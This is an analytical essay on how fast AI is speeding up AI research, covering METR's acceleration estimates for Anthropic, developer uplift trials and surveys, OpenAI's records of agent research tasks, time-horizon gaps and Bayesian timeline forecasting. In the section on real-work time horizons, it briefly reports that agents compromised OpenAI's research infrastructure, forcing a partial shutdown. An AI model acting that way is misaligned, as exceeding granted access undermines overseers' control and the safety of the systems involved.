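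METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9 times. A few weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

The table collects the estimates of the *acceleration factor*, the present rate of progress divided by an earlier baseline rate.

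| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026, two choices of breakpoint | 1.86 or 4.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range across analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

An AECI factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in about two. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a statement that the company's benchmark progress over the past year matched that "between October 2023 and October 2025". The overall judgement of about two draws on everything METR saw, not just the index result, and most but not all of the staff on the project shared it.

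METR's main analysis gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration factor, but reasonable changes to that analysis can lower the factor to 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, or raise it to 2.9. This wider range deserves more attention than the confidence interval, because a reader who relies on the interval alone will be too confident that a large acceleration has happened.

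A jump at Mythos would also lower the factor. METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change in slope afterwards, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the graph well. If that is what happened, some of the past year's gain came from a single step, and the continuing acceleration is below a factor of 1.9. This matters for forecasts because only the change in slope affects the rate of progress after the jump.

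### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first is right, 1.9 is probably too high. If the second is right, benchmark tuning may have inflated the other companies' progress, and 1.4 could be too low.

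After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. On this account, the 2024 break in the industry's best ECI score was a break at OpenAI, whose models then led the field, and Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025, looked about the same size and put its models in the lead, so each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

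Epoch's scores support part of this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year between Claude 2 (July 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), and by about 12.5 points a year from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), so there is no visible break in 2024. Over that second period, the best score from any company rose by almost 15 points a year, so the industry's baseline was about 1.2 times Anthropic's. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.2 gives 1.6, which accounts for a little over half of the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. This comparison is rough because METR used AECI and fitted lines instead of comparing end points.

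Differences in companies' rates of progress can also make the industry as a whole appear to accelerate. The frontier is set by whichever company is ahead, so it starts advancing faster when a company that is improving more quickly takes the lead, even if no company's own progress is speeding up at that moment. Benjamin Todd describes the same effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. This kind of acceleration stops once the faster company dominates.

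Late adoption of reinforcement learning doesn't explain everything, though. Epoch's table lists a thinking mode for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so Anthropic had a reasoning model at least seven months before the break. nostalgebraist's account therefore holds only if the large gains came from scaling the method up later, as they may well have. METR's conclusion is consistent with this, because it gives causes other than AI a large role in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree mostly about what has kept progress fast since then.

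### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It bases the estimate partly on elimination. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and reliance on compute mean that some other input would probably have to grow a lot to cause one. After looking at Anthropic's training compute, its staff became confident that faster compute scaling hadn't caused the change.

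Even with that finding, growth in training compute could have produced much of Anthropic's progress over the year. But if compute grew only as fast as before, it can't explain why progress became faster. The finding also weakens the suggestion from spring that unusually large training runs caused Anthropic's acceleration, though outsiders can't check the figures behind METR's confidence.

With compute ruled out, the growing use of AI labour is an obvious candidate explanation. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a smaller part. There were some signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

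Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Staff answered with little effort, and individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls and interviews are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but also with a much smaller effect.

If the contributions add up and the rate has doubled from 1 to 2, the 80% figure means that AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI's added help, the rate would be 1.2. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only 0.24 if the true acceleration factor is 1.3, but 1.6 if it is 3. METR's uncertainty about the size of the acceleration therefore matters more than moderate errors in the 80% figure.

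The causes also seem to have changed over the year. METR thinks that non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If the slope was constant after October 2025, AI's growing contribution must have offset a shrinking contribution from something else. A trend line can't show whether this happened. METR's judgement depends on internal evidence and is the part of the report that the public is least able to assess.

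### What outsiders can check

METR's original report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

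Readers can redraw the AECI graph and test other trend lines, as dprkay did, but the redactions prevent them from checking the explanation of the trend in the same way. Someone who trusts METR's competence and honesty should still update on METR's attribution of the trend to AI, but by less than its staff did after seeing the data. The disagreements within the team are a reason for further caution.

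Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to quantify. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

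Even the visible evidence covers only certain abilities. AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Scores could therefore rise much faster than AI's usefulness in messier research, as they could on METR's time-horizon tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises this as its main worry. METR mentions this risk but also notes signs that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

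The baseline may be wrong too. METR sees reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If so, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The acceleration factor depends heavily on the baseline. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7, a straight line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, compared with 15.5 in one of the earlier fits. A current rate of 29 points a year is 2.1 times the first figure and 1.9 times the second. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20 points a year, the factor would be 1.45.

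On the other hand, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Its estimate is an average over the past year, so it would understate the current rate if progress were still speeding up.

Finally, this evidence comes from one company. Anthropic's rate matters for the whole field while its models lead, but we would need similar evidence from OpenAI or Google to show that AI-assisted research speeds up progress generally. The closest available substitute is the factor of 1.4 with all developers included, which is much smaller than Anthropic's.

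### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration before METR finished its work. Its August 2026 risk report said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete task-based tests were reaching their ceiling.

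METR compared Anthropic's public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

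Anthropic's public statement compared research with AI to research without it, while METR's AECI result compares progress now with progress in the past. Both comparisons can give a factor of about two, but the two factors would be equal only if AI explained the whole acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the past rate, so AI speeds up present progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If research without AI would have slowed as ideas became harder to find, the benefit of AI would be larger than the historical comparison suggests.

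The difference between 1.9 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

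Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's evidence makes that view reasonable but doesn't settle it. A factor of 1.9 is slightly short of two, and the fastest sustained earlier rate might be higher than METR's baseline. But the policy doesn't require AI to explain the entire acceleration, and Anthropic needs only to *expect* a doubling, so a company whose progress is still accelerating could meet the condition before its average over the past year reaches two.

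METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold based on a growth rate is hard to enforce promptly because Anthropic needs several months of scores to estimate the rate, and by then it may have trained two or three more models.

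### What one doubling can show

A line with one breakpoint describes a single switch from one exponential to a faster one. If each index point still corresponds to the same fraction of a horizon doubling, a 1.9-fold speedup would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. METR's central estimate is therefore direct evidence of faster growth at Anthropic, but not of superexponential growth.

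However, the single breakpoint is partly an assumption of the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, proposed using the index to detect the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause. In a companion post, Epoch AI notes that the method looks for one breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be continuous. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore compares straight and broken lines with several curves that steepen over time, including quadratic, power-law and exponential ones.

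The past year's data would fit more than one of these shapes. Suppose Anthropic gained 29 index points between October 2025 and October 2026. It could have gained them at a constant rate of 29 a year, or at a rate that rose smoothly from 15 a year to 43. The two paths are never more than 3.5 points apart. On Epoch's public index, a recent model's score is uncertain by about three points in each direction, so scores from a few models aren't enough to reliably tell the two paths apart. AECI uses more benchmarks and may be more precise, but it also has the Mythos jump in the middle of the period.

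On the constant path, Anthropic is now improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. On the rising path, it is now improving them 2.9 times as fast, which is close to the upper end of what METR would find unsurprising. The table extends both paths and adds a third, on which progress returns to the old rate of 15 points a year after October 2026. The table's figures are points gained since October 2025.

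| Path | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster rate, then a return to the old one | 14.5 | 29 | 36.5 | 44 |
| Constant faster rate | 14.5 | 29 | 43.5 | 58 |
| Continuously rising rate | 11 | 29 | 54 | 86 |

By April 2027 the rising path would be more than ten points above the constant one, well outside the usual uncertainty for a single model. Forecasters could learn much more about whether the acceleration is continuing from those six extra months of scores than from all of the past year's. A steeper line still wouldn't prove that growth will run away, because a feedback loop below the threshold for runaway growth would also steepen the line for a while. Outsiders could apply the test on time only if Anthropic kept publishing scores for unreleased models, because public models alone gave a noticeably weaker picture of the acceleration in 2026.

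## Experiments, surveys and work records on how much AI speeds up research

METR's case that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. Timing people on similar work with and without AI is a more direct test, and METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, such as jsdom, which recreates most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long it took.

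Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating the savings by about 40 percentage points.

METR (2025) worried that readers would take this to mean that AI tools were useless in general, soon after its researchers had found that AI could complete tasks of one to two hours. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because METR bases its time horizons on people who are new to the code, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a one-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes. Work that took these developers an hour or two could therefore have been well beyond what AI could reliably do alone.

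The 19% figure is too old to apply to current tools. The developers' misjudgment still matters because most later estimates of *labour uplift* (how many times faster researchers work with AI) come from asking people.

### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It estimates that the new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

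AI multiplied the time developers took on a task by 1.19 in the first trial, in early 2025, and by 0.82 for the returning developers later. At face value, its effect on their speed improved by about 45% in roughly half a year. But METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the change, because the people and tasks most suited to AI were missing.

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

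METR says the bias is limited because selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority can still account for most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. AI then cuts the total time by 30.5%, from 100 hours to 69.5. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

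Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate. It has considered assigning AI use by developer instead of by task, so that each participant uses AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

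These results correspond to working about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI in late 2025. Cotra infers an uplift of about 10 for Anthropic a year later. The two estimates could be compatible, since Anthropic's staff use stronger models and METR's figure is probably too low. But uplift would have to double about three times in a year to rise from 1.2 to 10.

### What people report about their own work

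Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful AI made their work to them or their team). The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

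Both answers can be honest, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on experiments. With AI, the experiments take 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build five dashboards that would each have taken 20 hours by hand. All of this work would take 140 hours without AI, so the researcher reports working 3.5 times as fast. The experiments go only 1.33 times as fast. If the dashboards together are worth a tenth as much as the experiments, the week's output is worth only 1.1 times as much as before.

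METR considers value much closer to what matters for AI progress, but people also find it harder to judge. The first trial gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. Developers in that trial thought they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. With the same error, a reported threefold gain in speed would really be twofold, and a reported doubling of value would really be a 1.3-fold increase. People may not make the same error with newer tools, or when judging value.

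If people exaggerate by a constant factor, the trend in their answers is more reliable than the level. Asked about each year in the same words, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. That is growth of about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so these workers expected growth in their own uplift to slow. However, the 2025 figure depends on memory and the 2027 figure is a guess.

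METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this person had gained more in quantity than in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

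Staff surveys inside AI companies have had similar problems. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing made the responses hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

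METR suspects that when Anthropic's staff are asked about productivity, they think of the tasks they now do with AI, as the researcher with the dashboards does. This would inflate their answers, perhaps including the 12-fold gain that some reported informally in the autumn. METR recommends that companies ask about value and put the question to managers or people who study productivity, who may be more objective than the workers.

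### More code than finished software

Even an accurate figure for one person's speed on a task can't be applied directly to a whole company. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 64% as long, so the researchers are 1.56 times as fast overall. If coding took no time, they would be only 1.67 times as fast. The company's progress speeds up by less than this, because it also depends on computing power.

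Counting code changes can also exaggerate how much more people produce. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) then doubles. The developers may have done twice as much work, or they may have split the same work into smaller changes.

Even a real increase in coding may not produce a proportional increase in finished products. If coding activity tripled while software releases rose by 50%, each release would take twice as much activity as before.

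Data from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code, suggest that some work gets stuck before release. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that automated runs rose by 59%, while the median team's runs on its main branch, the shared version that usually leads to a release, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. Since only the 7% fall is for the median team, a few very active teams may account for part of the contrast.

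AI research might lose less along the way than this, because code for an experiment doesn't have to be good enough to release. But a company still needs to test which ideas work, often in expensive training runs, and combine the ones that do into one model. A count of code changes or experiments doesn't measure how many improvements reached that model.

### OpenAI's records of research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of what agents do inside an AI company. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. A November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to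 eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates vary widely with the kind of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Task | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
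| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

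Part of the rise since March may come from researchers giving agents different tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of everything else. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of all tasks, the overall success rate rises from 35% to 50% with no improvement in the agents. This is a realistic concern because monitoring and technical help were among the uses that had grown notably since January in OpenAI's September data. But researchers may have started to delegate harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

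For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably biases the sample towards tasks with results that are easy to check. Over the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so agents succeeded more than twice as often overall as they did alone. Success rates without help therefore understate how useful agents are to researchers who supervise them.

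Agent use has grown much faster than success rates. The average researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day. But an agent's day isn't equivalent to a person's, and a company with cheap access to its own models may run agents on work it would never have hired anyone to do.

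A better guide to uplift is how much researchers would give up to keep their agents. OpenAI asked 101 research staff to imagine losing their coding agents for three months. To keep the agents, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount and, in answer to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The answer about computing power implies a multiplier of about 1.4 if labour and compute contribute equally to research.

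These choices are hypothetical, but they fit METR's range of 1.4 to 2 for value and are far below 12. Infobae reports that in another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. That suggests a higher value, with agents worth more than one extra engineer per researcher, although an engineer may be worth less to a researcher than a colleague on the same team.

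An uplift of 1.7 would speed up software progress by only about 30% under Cotra's assumptions. If Anthropic's uplift were that low, AI could explain only a small part of the doubling that METR found there. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also doubt that AI explains most of it. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR, by contrast, was confident that training compute did not cause it.

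There is little sign yet of a similar acceleration in OpenAI's models themselves. TechRadar reports that the company's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and the two indexes use different benchmarks. But most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, so an average that starts in August 2025 would barely reflect its effects. Improvements that agents helped to find may also take months to reach a finished model.

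People still supply most of the main ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every core idea they named to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited only people. Infobae also reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

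### Are time horizons on real work much shorter?

Naam mainly argues that such records contradict METR's chart. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, a figure he adjusted upward to account for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Converting recent capability scores into METR-style horizons gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

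His conclusion about growth depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI's published rates are enough to roughly fit METR's S-shaped curve if we treat 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two task bands.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

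The 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubles every five months, between METR's old rate of seven months and its newer rate of four. The two horizons grow at different rates because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is still much shorter than on benchmarks. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is 14 to 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, about half the gap Naam finds at 80%.

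The estimates in the table are fragile, especially at 80% success, because that horizon is far shorter than the tasks in even the shorter band. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the estimated doubling time would fall from 19 months to 4.5 at 80% success, and from 5 months to 3.6 at 50%. Naam used OpenAI's monthly rates for more task lengths, which should make his estimate steadier. But the horizon at a high success rate is still very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are too vague, it can't reach 80%, however capable it is. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but its size is uncertain.

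OpenAI's figures might also be weak evidence of superexponential growth. Lifland expects success rates to fall less steeply with task length shortly before horizons begin to grow faster than exponentially. On the fitted curves, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October. However, if the March figure had been 15% instead of 13%, the drop in March would have been 41%, and almost all of the flattening would disappear. Changes in the tasks that researchers delegated could also have flattened the curve.

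The choice of tasks explains part of the gap in level. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and Witkin notes that METR itself lists these among the differences from real work. Few of the tasks involve a limited resource or heavily penalise a single mistake. Research at OpenAI often does both, since a badly launched training run can waste a lot of computing power.

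A task's estimated length also depends on who is doing it. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's typical programmer. If OpenAI's estimated task lengths are for its own researchers, this difference alone could shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third of those on METR's suite, and in early 2026 he saw no sign that this second gap was growing quickly.

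Four months of data are too few to show that the gap is growing now. At METR's four-month rate, the horizon would have doubled only once between June and October. The period was also unusual. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down part of its training system, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Agents may have failed more often under those restrictions even if the models kept improving. OpenAI also changed its methods between the September and November reports, and Google has published data for only one period, which can't show growth.

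Naam's figures are better evidence of how long agents' time horizons are now than of how fast they are growing. A forecaster who wants to know when agents will do research without supervision should start from a much shorter horizon than METR's headline figure. If the gap is 33-fold and stays constant, it amounts to about five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months at a four-month doubling time and almost three years at seven months.

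### Software tasks that are cheap to check

Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas was around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be about four times longer. His estimate put the horizon for such tasks between a month and several years, although he thought horizons at 90% reliability were much shorter.

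Easy checking helps because an agent can write tests first and then revise its program until it passes them. The agent can use failed tests to find its bad decisions and try again. Greenblatt tried this on two very large software projects and found that agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each. He spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance and occasionally had to remind them to keep going. The code was of low quality, and one of the programs was mostly worse than the best open-source alternative.

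By Greenblatt's own figures, the same models have a time horizon 40 to 60 times longer on these tasks than on typical work inside an AI company. A single time horizon therefore hides most of the variation between tasks, and Greenblatt and Naam can both be right about the tasks they looked at.

Greenblatt goes further and says that growth on such tasks is already well into its superexponential phase, because agents can keep recovering from their mistakes. If he is right, this is the first real example of what Kokotajlo predicted for time horizons in general. But his evidence is a few demonstrations and his own experiments, without a series of measurements over time. An unexpectedly long horizon shows that growth was faster than he had predicted, but showing that the doubling time is shrinking would require at least three reliable measurements at different dates.

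How much AI speeds up AI research depends on how much of the work takes little effort to check. Greenblatt thinks little of it does, apart from building internal tools, writing optimised versions of precisely specified experiments and running some small experiments. OpenAI's success rates broadly fit this view. Greenblatt had said that it is hard to tell whether a training environment is any good, and OpenAI's agents succeed at only 29% of tasks that involve building one. He had also said that agents struggle to build distributed systems step by step. This may help explain why they succeed at only 25% of tasks involving code that serves models, since such code usually runs across many machines.

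Greenblatt nevertheless almost doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He expects very strong performance on software tasks whose results can be checked to speed up at least some research, and he took the results as a sign that AI was improving faster overall than he had thought. He also believes that AI's judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. When he asked agents to improve an AI system that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

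## How much a shift from seven to four months should move a forecast

In the spring of 2025, Steve Newman's *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* started an argument about whether METR's study should make anyone expect AGI sooner. The argument took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters discuss their work. One commenter said it depended on what people already believed. The commenter thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, was right to go a bit lower, and that people at 10% or less should probably go up. The commenter was at 20 to 25% and planned to stay there.

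The commenter was almost certainly Eli Lifland. The comment mentions "my timelines model", and its numbers fit AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2031 in April 2025 and Kokotajlo's as 2027 until January 2025. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February, a month before METR published its study, mainly because of a separate argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. His change of mind is therefore little evidence of how much the study should move someone at 50%.

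As Lifland's answer implies, the same evidence can push people in opposite directions, under assumptions that we can write down and check.

### Newman's reading of the METR study

Newman disagreed with people who thought METR had shown that AGI, which he defined as AI capable of replacing most workers, would arrive within five years. METR projected that AI would do half of tidy, month-long software tasks by about then. Newman adjusted for two differences between this measure and real work. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter, and people who already know a project work about ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Together these make a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, which take 40 months at seven months per doubling. He expected further delays for messy tasks and for work outside software.

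One reader thought the factor of ten was far too large for long tasks. A newcomer may need ten times as long as an insider for a one-hour repair, but someone who must first learn the background to a month-long task might take two months in total, or six in a difficult field. Replacing the factor of ten with two shrinks Newman's adjustment to 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling. At four months per doubling, Newman's original factor of 50 adds 23 months instead of 40, so a sceptic who accepts the faster rate also has to shorten the delay.

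Newman had planned to end by saying that AGI almost certainly couldn't arrive within five years. A week before he published, METR released early results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that supported the faster trend, and he dropped that ending. He still thought readers could learn little about AGI from the study, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

The same reader, probably Ryan Greenblatt, replied that this couldn't be right. If METR had found that month-long tasks were 20 years away, most people would have expected AGI later, so they must take a finding of five years, or perhaps two and a half, as a reason to expect it sooner. The exception is people who had expected even faster progress, and the reader agreed that those with a median of 2027 should have moved their forecasts later.

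Newman answered that if the horizon doubles every three and a half months, going from o3's 1.5 hours to one month takes about 24 months. Newman then added two years to get from there to AGI, which gives 2029, later than the most aggressive forecasts. By the end of the exchange, the two mostly agreed about the aggressive forecasts but disagreed about how much the study should change everyone else's.

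### One piece of evidence and three forecasters

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis $H_i$ after someone sees evidence $E$:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the person gave to seeing this evidence at all.

A forecaster might compare three hypotheses about time horizons: superexponential growth, steady growth with a four-month doubling time, and steady growth with a seven-month doubling time. The evidence is the shift in METR's measured doubling time from about seven months to about four. The forecaster might give this shift a probability of 0.25 under superexponential growth, 0.6 under steady four-month growth, and 0.1 under steady seven-month growth, where it would have to be a fluke or a brief spurt. The probability under superexponential growth is only 0.25 because the doubling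 time would keep falling, and METR might just as well have measured it when it was still near seven months or had already dropped to two.

Suppose also that in 2025 the chance of AGI by 2027 is 80% if growth is superexponential, 15% if the doubling time stays at four months, and 2% if it stays at seven. All these numbers are invented to show how such estimates combine.

Ana gives the three hypotheses prior probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Her chance of AGI by 2027 is therefore

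$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.514$$

When she learns of the shift, she multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.15, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.29, gives posteriors of 52%, 41% and 7%. With those weights, her chance of AGI by 2027 is 48%. Ben and Chloe do the same calculation from different priors.

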